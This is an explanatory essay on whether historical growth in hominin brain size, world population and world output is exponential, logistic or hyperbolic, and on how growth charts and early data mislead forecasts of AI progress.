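# Is past growth exponential or logistic? Hominid brain size, world population and world GDP as guides to AI progress

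## The three records and the growth laws they are tested against

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate, the change per unit of time divided by its present size, stays constant, for example at 2% a year. Logistic growth looks almost the same at first, then slows as the quantity approaches a fixed ceiling, which gives the curve a stretched S shape. Many arguments about the future of artificial intelligence depend on which of these patterns people expect AI progress to follow. Because AI has a short history, people on both sides often draw evidence from three longer records: the brain size of human ancestors, world population, and world economic output. On ordinary axes, population and output stay close to zero for a long time and then climb almost vertically, a shape called a hockey-stick curve. Brain size rises much less steeply, starting at about a third of its present level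 and growing in two phases with a plateau between them.

### What the records measure

Soft tissue rarely fossilises, so palaeoanthropologists estimate brain size from the space inside the braincase, called cranial capacity or endocranial volume. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils spanning 3.19 million years. Over about that span, the typical volume rose from roughly 450 millilitres, slightly more than a chimpanzee's, to between 1,300 and 1,500. Older and popular writing calls these species hominids. Specialists now mostly use "hominins" for humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line, and keep "hominids" for a wider family that includes the great apes. Some specialists still use both words, as Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve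 (2023) do in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) joins several older sets of world population estimates into one series. David Roodman was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. The series has 125,000 humans in 1 million BCE, 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 7.62 billion in 2019.

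The same study supplies world GDP, or gross world product, the total output of the world economy in a year. At 1990 prices it starts at $50 million, stands at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. No accounts exist for most of that time. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman multiplied the population estimate by $400 a head, a subsistence income, so the output record for that era is the population record in different units. Income per head had reached only $712 by 1820, so before the nineteenth century the output curve mostly repeats the population curve and shouldn't be counted as separate confirmation of the same pattern.

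People draw opposite lessons from this material. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to the technical study, stresses that the economy has, on average, doubled faster as it has grown. If that continued, the future would look nothing like the present, and the technical study names AI as the most likely cause of another large rise. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson reached a related view by treating history as a series of separate exponential eras. He suggested that another might begin within a century, with the world economy doubling in weeks.

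In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis argues that every natural growth process that looks exponential eventually proves to be an S-curve, and uses this to dispute the runaway progress that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had forecast. The Slate Star Codex essay *1960* takes an intermediate position, that population grew faster than exponentially for a very long time but stopped doing so around 1960. The pattern of brain growth is also disputed. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found that brains grew faster in the more recent lineages.

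### Four growth laws

In the equations, N is the size of the quantity, N₀ its size at the start, t the time since then, and dN/dt the rate at which N changes.

Linear growth adds the same amount, c, in every period:

dN/dt = c, with the solution N = N₀ + ct

A town that gains 2,000 residents every year grows linearly. Its growth rate falls each year because 2,000 is a smaller share of a larger population.

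Exponential growth adds an amount proportional to what is already there:

dN/dt = rN, with the solution N = N₀e^(rt)

Here r is the growth rate and e is the constant 2.718. The doubling time, meaning the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate, is constant at 0.693 divided by r, or about 35 years at 2% a year. Roodman repeats a 1960 observation by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues that if two populations each grow at the same rate r, so does their total. An explanation of exponential growth therefore doesn't require any contact between individuals, while explanations of the remaining two laws do.

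Logistic growth has a term for crowding:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), with the solution N = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀)e^(−rt))

K is the ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity. N/K is the share of the ceiling already used, and the bracket is the share still free. While N is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential at rate r. As N rises, individuals compete for scarce resources and the relative growth rate falls in proportion to the bracket. Absolute growth per year peaks when N reaches half of K, the inflection point, and then shrinks towards zero. Other formulas also give S-shaped curves, and all such curves are called sigmoid.

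Hyperbolic growth has contact of the helpful kind, as when one village copies another's plough:

dN/dt = sN^(1+B), with B above 0 and the solution N = (N₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

The exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on N. Doubling N multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. The constant s is the growth rate at N = 1. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive the case B = 1 by counting pairs. N people can form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is close to N²/2 for large N, so if growth depends on encounters between two people, dN/dt is proportional to N². The solution then simplifies to N = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is the date at which N goes to infinity.

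Every hyperbolic curve has such a date. Von Foerster's group fitted this law to world population and put theirs at 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. Bellina and colleagues attribute the infinity to the assumption that time is continuous. A version of the model that advances in steps still grows explosively, but it is finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, applies these equations to AI systems that help build their successors. It argues that although something will stop the real process before T, the hyperbola may still be the best simple description until then. Because N changes so fast near T, a fit that holds only briefly can cover an enormous range of sizes.

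The same paper shows that the linear, exponential and hyperbolic laws are one equation with different exponents. Growth proportional to N to the power 0 is linear, to the power 1 exponential, and to any power above 1 hyperbolic. Powers between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential. For example, a power of one half makes N grow with the square of time. Exponential growth requires an exponent of exactly 1, which is why economists call it a knife-edge case. The logistic law does not fit this equation because it needs the extra constant K.

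For comparison, all four laws start at N = 100 with a growth rate of 2% a year. The linear law adds 2 a year. The logistic law has a ceiling of 1,000, and the hyperbolic law has B = 1.

| Law | Growth rate at 100 | Growth rate at 800 | Years from 100 to 200 | Years from 200 to 400 | Years from 400 to 800 | Years from 800 to 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2% | 0.25% | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
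| Exponential | 2% | 2% | 34.7 | 34.7 | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| Logistic | 2% | 0.44% | 36.5 | 44.1 | 80.6 | never |
| Hyperbolic | 2% | 16% | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

All four start with a doubling time of 34.7 years, since doubling time depends only on the current growth rate. Their first doublings take different lengths of time because their growth rates diverge before the doubling is complete. Each doubling of the hyperbolic series takes half as long as the one before, and all of them fall before year 50. The exponential and logistic series differ by less than two years in the first doubling, even though the logistic is about to slow greatly.

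### Growth rate against size

Dividing each equation by N gives a growth rate of c/N for linear growth, r for exponential, r(1 − N/K) for logistic and sN^B for hyperbolic. None of these depends on time, so the laws can be tested by plotting a quantity's growth rate against its size. Exponential growth gives a flat line, and logistic growth gives a straight line that falls from r to zero at the ceiling. Hyperbolic growth gives a rising line, which is straight if B is 1 and curved otherwise.

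For real data, the growth rate between two consecutive observations is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later size to the earlier one, divided by the number of years between them. In Roodman's population series, population rose from 168 million in 1 CE to 265 million in 1000 CE, which is a growth rate of 0.046% a year. From 1700 to 1820 it rose from 603 million to 1,042 million, or 0.46% a year. Population was about four times larger in the second period and its growth rate was ten times higher, so the plot climbs between those two points.

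Hanson plotted world product this way. Hanson admits that the plot is noisier than the usual curve over time, because growth rates are noisy. But it doesn't require choosing a reference date, as plots of long histories do if the time axis is also logarithmic.

A falling line does not establish a ceiling, because the line also falls under linear growth and under every power between 0 and 1. The logistic law differs in that its growth rate approaches zero at a definite size. Under the other laws the rate keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the quantity grows without limit. The plot therefore supports a maximum only if the data reach far enough to show where the line is heading.

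Similarly, a growth rate that rises with N need not make N infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a growth rate proportional to the logarithm of N. This rate rises forever, so N grows faster than any exponential, yet N is finite at every date. A rate proportional to a small power of N does make N infinite at a finite date, but the two would be hard to tell apart in rough historical data. A rising plot is therefore good evidence against a constant growth rate, but much weaker evidence that the formula reaches infinity at some date.

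The length of the gaps between data points also affects the estimates. Gingerich found that hominin brain size changed more than a thousand times faster from one generation to the next than over the whole record, because most short-term changes cancel out. Plotting growth rates from short and long gaps together therefore requires care. Roodman found a milder form of this problem in world output since 10,000 BCE. Using one figure per decade after 1950, instead of one per year, raised the estimate of B from 0.43 to 0.55.

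### What "exponential or logistic" leaves out

The growth rate is constant under the exponential law and only falls under the logistic law. Estimates of world population and world output both show growth rates that climbed for thousands of years, so neither law can describe the whole of either record. Asking only whether growth is exponential or logistic therefore omits the hyperbolic law, under which the growth rate rises. Hanson notes that variations on logistic growth have long been popular for estimating population trends but seem inadequate over the very long term.

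A record can also be a series of separate exponentials, each faster than the one before. Hanson's simplest version adds them up. The total grows at roughly the rate of its largest term until a faster-growing term, at first too small to notice, overtakes it. Fitted to world product, the sum has a hunting era with a doubling time of about 230,000 years, a farming era with 860 years and an industrial era with 15. A fourth term, with a doubling time of 58 years, falls between the farming and industrial terms. Hanson found it hard to interpret and suspected that it was there only to smooth the transition.

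On a plot of growth rate against size, this model looks like a staircase, with a flat stretch for each era and a jump between eras. One explanation Hanson considers is that a faster way of growing may be unavailable until the economy is large, dense or skilled enough to support it. A noisy staircase with few steps looks much like a ramp, so a hyperbola and a series of exponentials can fit the same points about equally well. Their forecasts are very different, because the growth rate should be rising now if growth is hyperbolic, but if it is a series of exponentials, the rate should stay steady, possibly for a long time, until the next jump, if there is one.

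A record can also follow different growth laws in different periods. Several of the models Hanson cites combine acceleration over most of human history with an approach to a limit in recent decades.

### How many doublings each record contains

All these laws are about what happens to the growth rate as a quantity multiplies, so a record is informative only if the quantity has multiplied many times over. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the end value divided by the start value. Using the species averages of Tattersall and colleagues for brains and the series of Roodman for population and output, the counts are these:

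| Record | Start | End | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cranial capacity, *Australopithecus afarensis* to living people | 446 ml | 1,330 ml | 1.6 |
| World population, 1 million BCE to 2019 | 0.125 million | 7,620 million | 15.9 |
| World population, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 4 million | 7,620 million | 10.9 |
| Gross world product, 1 million BCE to 2019 | $0.05 billion | $73,640 billion | 20.5 |
| Gross world product, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | $1.6 billion | $73,640 billion | 15.5 |

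The number of doublings in brain size depends slightly on the end points. Gingerich's fitted trend line gives 1.9, and the widest span between two species averages gives at most 2.3. That span runs from *Ardipithecus ramidus*, which lived about 4.4 million years ago and whose one measurable skull held 300 to 350 ml, to Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*, whose average of 1,499 ml was above that of people today.

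World population doubled about as many times in each of three very different periods, with 5 doublings in the first 990,000 years, 5.4 in the ten thousand years up to 1 CE and 5.5 in the two thousand years since. Each period therefore covers a decent range of population sizes. Large errors in the early figures have a limited effect on the count of doublings. A starting value that is wrong by a factor of two shifts it by exactly one, out of sixteen for population or twenty for output. Errors in the dates also affect the growth rate, which depends on timing as well as on the number of doublings.

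Hominid brain size grew too little for hyperbolic growth to be easy to detect. With B = 0.55, the value Roodman prefers for world output, a hyperbolic law multiplies the growth rate by about 370 over the output record since 10,000 BCE. If cranial capacity followed a law with the same B, its growth rate would be multiplied by only 1.8 over the rise from 446 to 1,330 ml. The first increase would be hard to miss in a plot. Detecting the second would mean finding less than a doubling of the growth rate in a few hundred fossils, and Tattersall and colleagues report that two methods of measuring a single skull from Java gave volumes about 10 percent apart, 870 and 959 ml.

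The brain size row in Hanson's table of growth eras covers the largest brain of any animal over the last 550 million years, so its roughly 16 doublings do not strengthen the hominin fossil evidence. The largest animal brain doubled about every 34 million years. The hominin trend is about twenty times faster and covers less than one percent of the time.

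## What a linear time axis shows and hides

Most people see these records plotted as size against time rather than growth rate against size. Both axes are usually linear, so equal distances represent equal amounts or equal numbers of years. Very different histories look alike on such a chart. The table gives four invented ones, all of which reach 100 in the year 2000. The exponential series doubles every 20 years. The logistic series starts with the same growth rate and has a ceiling of 1,000. The hyperbolic series is 1,000 divided by the number of years left until 2010. The jump series grows by 0.1% a year until 1960, rises in a straight line for forty years and then returns to slow growth.

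| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 1900 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| 1940 | 12.5 | 13.7 | 14.3 | 3.5 |
| 1960 | 25 | 27.0 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 1980 | 50 | 52.6 | 33.3 | 51.8 |
| 2000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2020 | 200 | 182 | infinite in 2010 | 102 |

On a chart that stops in 2000, all four series stay near the bottom for a century and end with a steep rise. The exponential and logistic series always differ by less than 3 points, which is under three millimetres on a chart ten centimetres tall. Twenty years later, the exponential series has doubled, the logistic series has not quite doubled, the hyperbolic formula no longer works and the jump series has barely changed. A hockey-stick shape is therefore good evidence that most of the growth came late, but little evidence of anything else, including which kind of growth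 produced it or how it will continue.

### The knee moves with the chart

The point where a hockey stick seems to turn upwards is often called the knee. On a chart of the exponential series from 1800 to 2000, the value for 1900 is at 3% of the chart's height, because the series doubles five more times by 2000. If the chart runs to 2100, the value for 2000 is at 3%, and the steep climb of the twentieth century becomes part of the flat stretch before the knee.

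One way to date the knee is to find where the curve's slope passes 45 degrees on a square chart. This puts the knee in 1944 if the chart ends in 2000, and in 2032 if it ends in 2100. The quantity grows at 3.5% a year throughout, so neither date marks a change in its growth rate.

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) contains a diagram of exponential growth with the "knee of curve" labelled. Kurzweil argued that people a thousand years ago expected an unchanging future because exponential trends were then so flat that they looked like no trend at all. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, objected in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that an exponential curve on a linear chart looks nearly vertical wherever the chart ends. Kelly's essay reproduces drawings by Philip Winston that extend a curve by ten years at a time. With each extension, the part that had looked vertical became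 part of the flat stretch, and a new vertical part appeared at the edge.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that its consequences differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, it mattered to a few thousand scientists. When the network later grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, the curve had the same shape but the effect on the world was far larger. This is a fair point about networks. But the threshold is then the number of people a network has to reach before it changes their lives, and anyone who claims that such a threshold exists has to argue for it separately, because the bend in the chart is not evidence for it.

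Some bends do mark events, such as the change in 1960 in the jump series. The date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity is also the same however long the chart is, so Kelly's objection applies to exponential growth but not to hyperbolic growth. (The knee that appears on the way there still moves.) A simple check is to end the chart earlier. If both charts end in 1950, the exponential's knee moves back to 1902 and the jump series has no knee. So if a chart of some AI measure seems to take off in its last year or two, that alone is no reason to think anything changed then.

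Over short periods, the linear axis misleads in the opposite direction, because a short piece of an exponential looks straight. Within any five years, the exponential series in the table stays within half a percent of a straight line. Kurzweil blamed this for many poor forecasts by experts. He gave the example of biochemists in 1990 who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish the rest in fifteen years.

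### What a logarithmic vertical axis reveals and conceals

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 50 to 100. If the vertical axis is logarithmic and time stays linear, the exponential series becomes a straight line whose slope is its growth rate. It has no knee, and it stays straight if the chart is extended to 2100. The hyperbolic series still curves upwards. The logistic series follows the straight line and then bends towards its ceiling, while the jump series becomes two almost level lines with a steep step between them. Most of the series that look alike on a linear chart can therefore be told apart. The exponential and logistic series still look alike before 2000, though, because the logistic series has reached only a tenth of its ceiling by then.

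The drawback is that absolute size is no longer visible. The doubling from 1800 to 1820 takes up as much height as the doubling from 1980 to 2000, although the later one adds about 500 times as much.

A late slowdown also looks small. Between 1800 and 2000 the exponential series doubles ten times, so each doubling takes up a tenth of the chart's height. If growth had stopped in 1980, the quantity would end at half its trend value, but the last point would be only a tenth of the chart's height below the trend line. If the growth rate had halved in 1980 instead, the quantity would end 29% below its trend value, and the last point would be a twentieth of the height below the line. Longer records hide a slowdown even more. World population has doubled about sixteen times since 1 million BCE, so a chart of the whole record would show the loss of half of humanity as a drop of 6% of its height.

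This affects logistic growth more than most other kinds. The inflection point is at half the maximum, one doubling below the ceiling. On a logarithmic chart that covers ten doublings, the curve is therefore nine tenths of the way up when it reaches the inflection point.

### Counting years backwards from now

Both axes of Kurzweil's best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", are logarithmic. The horizontal axis gives the number of years before the present at which a major event happened, such as the first multicellular life, agriculture or the telephone. The vertical axis gives the number of years until the next event on the list. The points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present. In a second version with a linear time axis, nearly all of them are bunched at the right-hand edge. Kurzweil argued that the line does not depend on his choice of events, since a plot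 of fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan has the same slope. Theodore Modis, a physicist, merged such lists into fewer than thirty "canonical milestones", which also fall on a line.

Two features of this design can produce a straight line, or make one straighter, whatever the actual history. One is the date from which the years are counted back. Counting from 2020 puts an event in 2010 at 10 on the axis. Counting from 2100 puts it at 90, almost a full power of ten further along, while an event in 8000 BCE moves by less than 1%. The choice of end date therefore hardly moves the old points, but it determines whether the recent ones stay on the line.

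The list of milestones matters more. The vertical axis shows the gap between two entries that somebody chose to write down, rather than a measured quantity like population, and people remember recent events in finer detail. Suppose an author picks about three milestones from the last hundred years, three from the nine hundred years before that, and so on back through each power of ten. The gap between each milestone and the next will then be roughly half the time from that milestone to the present, and the double logarithmic chart will show a straight line, whatever actually happened.

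Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reprints 27 milestones from Modis's list, from the origin of the Milky Way 10 billion years ago to the internet 5 years ago. That is about three for each power of ten. Of the 26 gaps between milestones, 25 are between 34% and 75% of the earlier milestone's age. The entries also vary in breadth. One, dated to 430 million years ago, covers some 200 million years, including the Cambrian explosion, the first trees and the first insects, amphibians and reptiles. Another covers only the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

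Kevin Drum, a blogger who otherwise accepted Kurzweil's forecast, noticed that the countdown chart stopped about thirty years short of the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kelly used this in The Technium to argue that the chart would have pointed at "now" whenever anyone had drawn it. Had Benjamin Franklin plotted it in 1800, Kelly wrote, he would have concluded that the singularity was happening in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument survives.)

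Modis's list allows a rough test of this. If we count back from 1800 and leave out later events, the gaps after agriculture, writing, Greek democracy, the fall of Rome and the Renaissance are between 45% and 93% of each milestone's age. On axes that cover so many powers of ten, the points still lie close to a line, although the last two drift away from it. A compiler in 1800 would probably have filled those gaps with events of the 1700s that seem minor today. The line slopes only if the list gets denser towards the present, so Kelly overstated when he claimed that any graph with two logarithmic axes has a singularity at the present. Events spaced evenly, say one every hundred years, would give a level line.

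Kurzweil told both critics that a line on a logarithmic time axis should not be extended, and that such an axis cannot reach into the future anyway. A straight line supports a forecast, he wrote, only if the time axis is linear, the vertical axis is logarithmic, and the forecaster has checked that the technologies involved won't run into a limit. On his account, the countdown charts show only that change has accelerated in the past. This concession does not solve the selection problem, because a list with more entries near the present will also show past acceleration.

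Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run historical trends, offers a more serious defence. Korotayev first corrects Kurzweil, who calls the pattern exponential. An exponential would be straight on the version with linear time, and that version curves sharply. Korotayev then turns each gap into a rate (one event divided by the years until the next) and finds that the milestones fit

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

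where t is the calendar year. This is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029, and it accounts for 99.9% of the variation. His main evidence is a second list, which Alexander Panov compiled in Moscow while Modis was working in Geneva. Neither knew of the other, they had no source in common, and only one milestone has the same name and date in both lists. Yet Panov's list gives nearly the same curve, with infinity in 2027. Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about how both men selected and dated their events, and that this agreement overcame them.

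The agreement is weaker than it looks. Two people can use different books and still share the habit of recording recent times in more detail, and even spacing on a logarithmic scale is enough to give a curve of this form. It is also unsurprising that the two dates are close, because both men were writing around 2000 and their lists run up to the 1990s. Panov's final gap, from 1950 to 1991, is alone enough to make such a curve reach infinity in the mid-2020s. The fit is very high partly because the data span eight powers of ten, so a curve can miss a point by a factor of two with almost no effect on the fit.

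Korotayev's better argument is that these curves resemble the hyperbola von Foerster's group fitted to world population, since nobody can choose which centuries' people to count. But that supports the population record and doesn't fix the problem with the milestone lists. Korotayev doesn't expect a literal singularity, because population followed such a curve and then left it. Modis, whose milestones supplied the data, rejects the idea of a singularity and expects an S-curve.

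### How people read growth charts

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people the first years of a series in which each figure was about 2.7 times the one before, and asked them to estimate the value in the tenth year. Exponential growth would have taken it to about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the answers were below half of that value and two thirds were below a tenth of it.

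*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* summarises the earlier results with a model in which people multiply by a constant factor each year, rather than adding a constant amount, but the factor is far too small. They typically use less than a fifth of the true exponent. Over five years, the series in the 1975 experiment grows by a factor of 148, while a fifth of its exponent gives a factor of 2.7. "Correct" here means that growth stays exponential, which no short run of numbers can guarantee. A person who expected a ceiling would also have answered low, and in many real cases would have been right. But caution about ceilings probably doesn't explain an error this large, because the error changes with how experimenters put the question.

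Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people did considerably better when the same kind of process was shown as a falling series. Even then, only about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave the answer that followed from the statistics. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, an experiment from the COVID-19 pandemic, people made smaller errors when they were given doubling times instead of daily growth rates. In two versions of the task, 83% and 91% of people expected others to underestimate the number of cases, but they then underestimated it too.

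*Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) reports an experiment in which 521 people extended linear and exponential trends in scatterplots, either by pointing to a position or by naming a number. They extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy. The error was smaller when the vertical axis was logarithmic, and among people with more mathematical knowledge.

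In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) come closest to testing the moving knee. In April 2020 they showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics, with average growth of 31% to 38% a day, and asked for the number of cases on day 30. They plotted each epidemic on linear and logarithmic axes, with each axis ending at either 1,000 or 10,000 cases. The same data looked flatter on the linear chart with the taller axis, much as the twentieth century does on a chart that runs to 2100. For the faster epidemics, volunteers underestimated the most on this chart. On the logarithmic charts, the height of the axis made no difference, and estimates were close to correct at 31% growth. At the highest growth rates, though, a logarithmic chart was no better than a linear one whose axis fitted the data.

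A larger experiment seems to contradict this. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed 2,074 people in the United States the country's total deaths up to 18 April 2020, on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. They asked whether deaths had increased more in the six days before 6 April or in the six days after. Their regression results imply that about 84% answered correctly with the linear chart and 41% with the logarithmic one. For an invented disease, the figures were about 92% and 10%, the latter far worse than guessing. People who saw a logarithmic curve flatten evidently thought that fewer people were dying, when only the growth rate had fallen.

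The logarithmic group also made worse forecasts for the following week, and they were too high. About 30% of them fell within the range that a standard statistical model predicted, compared with 41% in the linear group.

Most of the conflict comes from differences between the tasks. Hutzler and colleagues asked people to continue very fast growth, after explaining logarithmic axes to them. Romano and colleagues asked which of two periods had added more deaths, and a logarithmic axis hides such absolute amounts. Their forecasting task also involved a slowing epidemic. Deaths rose from 39,014 to 54,256 in the week in question, less than 5% a day, so people who assumed the earlier exponential growth would continue would have predicted too many.

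In both their study and a summary for general readers, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, Romano and colleagues concluded that the media should use linear axes by default. That advice suits a public that wants to know how many people are dying, but not anyone trying to tell whether a growth rate is constant, which a linear chart can't show. It is also uncertain whether the choice of axis changes opinions much. Ryan and Evers (2021) showed people case curves for four countries on either a linear or a logarithmic axis and, according to Romano and colleagues, also found an effect on policy preferences, but a Canadian study found none.

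## Why early data rarely reveal a ceiling

While a quantity is far below its ceiling, exponential and logistic growth look nearly the same on both linear and logarithmic axes. The gap between the two curves can be calculated exactly, and at that stage it is usually smaller than the measurement error.

Far enough back in time, every logistic curve is nearly an exponential, E = Ae^(rt), where A is a constant. Call this the matching exponential. It is the path the quantity would have taken if it had no ceiling. In terms of E, the logistic solution is

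N = KE / (K + E)

and its shortfall, as a fraction of E, is

1 − N/E = E / (K + E) = N/K

When the logistic curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is that same percentage below its matching exponential. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% below the exponential, and at 50% of the ceiling it is 50% below.

If measurements are off by 20%, a single reading isn't enough to distinguish logistic from exponential growth until the quantity reaches about a fifth of its ceiling. By then, it is fewer than two and a half doublings from that ceiling. Errors of that size are common outside the laboratory. Modis (2007) recalls in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that when he returned to a series on AIDS victims in the United States after ten years, some of the old figures had changed by up to 80%.

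More readings help if their errors are independent. Averaging a hundred readings that are each off by 20% reduces the error to about 2%, and Armstrong, in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, accepts that enough data of this kind would separate the two curves. But errors in a long record often share a cause. If a testing programme reaches a steadily smaller share of the sick, its counts fall further and further below the true number, and the curve bends even if cases are not nearing a ceiling.

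### Three ceilings, one beginning

The quantities in this table all start at 1 and would double every period if nothing held them back.

| Period | No ceiling | Ceiling 10 | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.8 | 24.4 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 9.3 | 56.4 | 113.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.9 | 91.2 | 506 |

After three periods, the quantity with a ceiling of 10 is 41% below the exponential. (It has used 47% of its ceiling. The gap is slightly smaller than that because the exponential in the table also starts at 1, while the matching exponential would start a little higher.) With 10% noise, one reading would be enough to detect this gap. The other two quantities are 6.5% and 0.7% below the exponential and about 6% apart. With the same noise, one reading would not be enough to distinguish either of them from the exponential,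 or the two from each other, although one ceiling is ten times the other.

The gap passes 10% during the fourth period for the ceiling of 100 and during the seventh for the ceiling of 1,000. A ceiling ten times higher delays that point by only 3.3 doublings. A record without a bend is therefore decent evidence against a ceiling just above the present level, but we can't use it to tell whether the ceiling is a hundred times higher, a million times higher, or absent.

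This comparison is too generous because it assumes the forecaster knows how fast the quantity would grow without a ceiling. Usually the forecaster has to estimate that rate from the same data. The quantity with a ceiling of 10 has the values 1, 1.8, 3.1 and 4.7 in periods 0 to 3. An exponential that starts at 1.04 and grows by 68% a period stays within 5% of all four. With 10% noise, even a quantity almost halfway to its ceiling could be mistaken for a slower exponential.

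The inflection date is also unknown. Early in the process, the ceiling and the inflection date affect the curve only through the constant A = Ke^(−rt₀), where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the inflection date. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection one doubling time later leaves A unchanged. Early data can therefore be enough to estimate A and r quite well and still fit many different ceilings, each with its own inflection date. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* (Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues, 2020) also points out that a small error in the growth rate becomes an exponentially larger error in the ceiling.

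### The part of the equation that hasn't acted yet

Armstrong explains the difficulty through the damping term (1 − N/K) in the logistic growth rate, r(1 − N/K). As N rises from 2% to 4% of the ceiling K, the growth rate falls from 0.98r to 0.96r. A forecaster has to detect that small drop to estimate the ceiling from this stretch of data.

The damping need not be logistic. It follows a straight line in the logistic equation because the equation assumes something simple, such as that every infected person meets people at random from the whole population. Real people have different numbers of friends, who are often friends of one another, and they change their behaviour during an epidemic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) replaces the bracket with a general damping function that starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. In one of its examples, the function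 stays at 1 until the quantity reaches half its ceiling and then falls in a straight line. Growth is exactly exponential up to that point, so even unlimited perfect measurements from before it contain no information about the ceiling.

Three exact data points would determine a logistic curve, because it has three constants, but only if the forecaster already knows the curve is logistic. Choosing that formula for convenience gives what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty". They illustrate this by simulating a disease in two groups, one with a tenth of the population and the other with the rest. They ran the simulation twice, with different immunity levels and incubation periods, and the two case curves were indistinguishable for 18 days before separating sharply. Sales of new products can behave the same way, because the first buyers are enthusiasts and the eventual size of the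 market depends on everyone else.

None of this favours the exponential. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook calls it naive to expect exponential growth to continue forever just because the data so far are statistically indistinguishable from an exponential curve.

### Tests on simulated curves

Simulations show how much data is needed to estimate a ceiling in the easiest case, when the true curve is logistic and the forecaster knows it. Cook simulated a curve with a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at time 0. He drew 16 readings at random times, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. He planned to repeat this 1,000 times for each stretch of data.

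| Readings between times | Share of the ceiling reached | Fitted ceilings (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 and −2 | 12% | software found no solution |
| −5 and 0 | 50% | software found no solution |
| −5 and 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| −5 and 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Taking more readings from the same stretch didn't help the software find a solution, but it narrowed the range when a solution existed. A reader of Cook's post analyzed 10,000 readings from the left tail with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values instead of one best fit. The method recovered the growth rate well, but the ceiling and the inflection date remained poorly determined.

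A much larger study is more encouraging. Modis and Alain Debecker ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each reading is accurate to within 10%, Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, reports, the ceiling will be within 20% of the true value with 90% confidence. (Modis's 2007 article puts the confidence at 95%.)

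Cook's software failed with about the same share of the curve, and noise probably explains much of the difference between that result and Modis's rule. Cook's noise had the same absolute size throughout, so at time −5, where the curve's value is 0.007, a typical error was seven times the true value. Modis's rule assumes that every reading, even the smallest, is accurate to within 10%. The rule is also hard to use in advance, because the first half of a logistic curve ends at the inflection point. The forecaster must therefore already know that growth per year has peaked, which is often what the fit was meant to determine.

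Early fits also tend to underestimate the ceiling. Modis warns that fitting programs generally favour low ceilings and that noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it unfolded, and the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. A logistic curve's inflection point falls at half its ceiling, so early estimates of the ceiling likewise tend to be about twice the current level.

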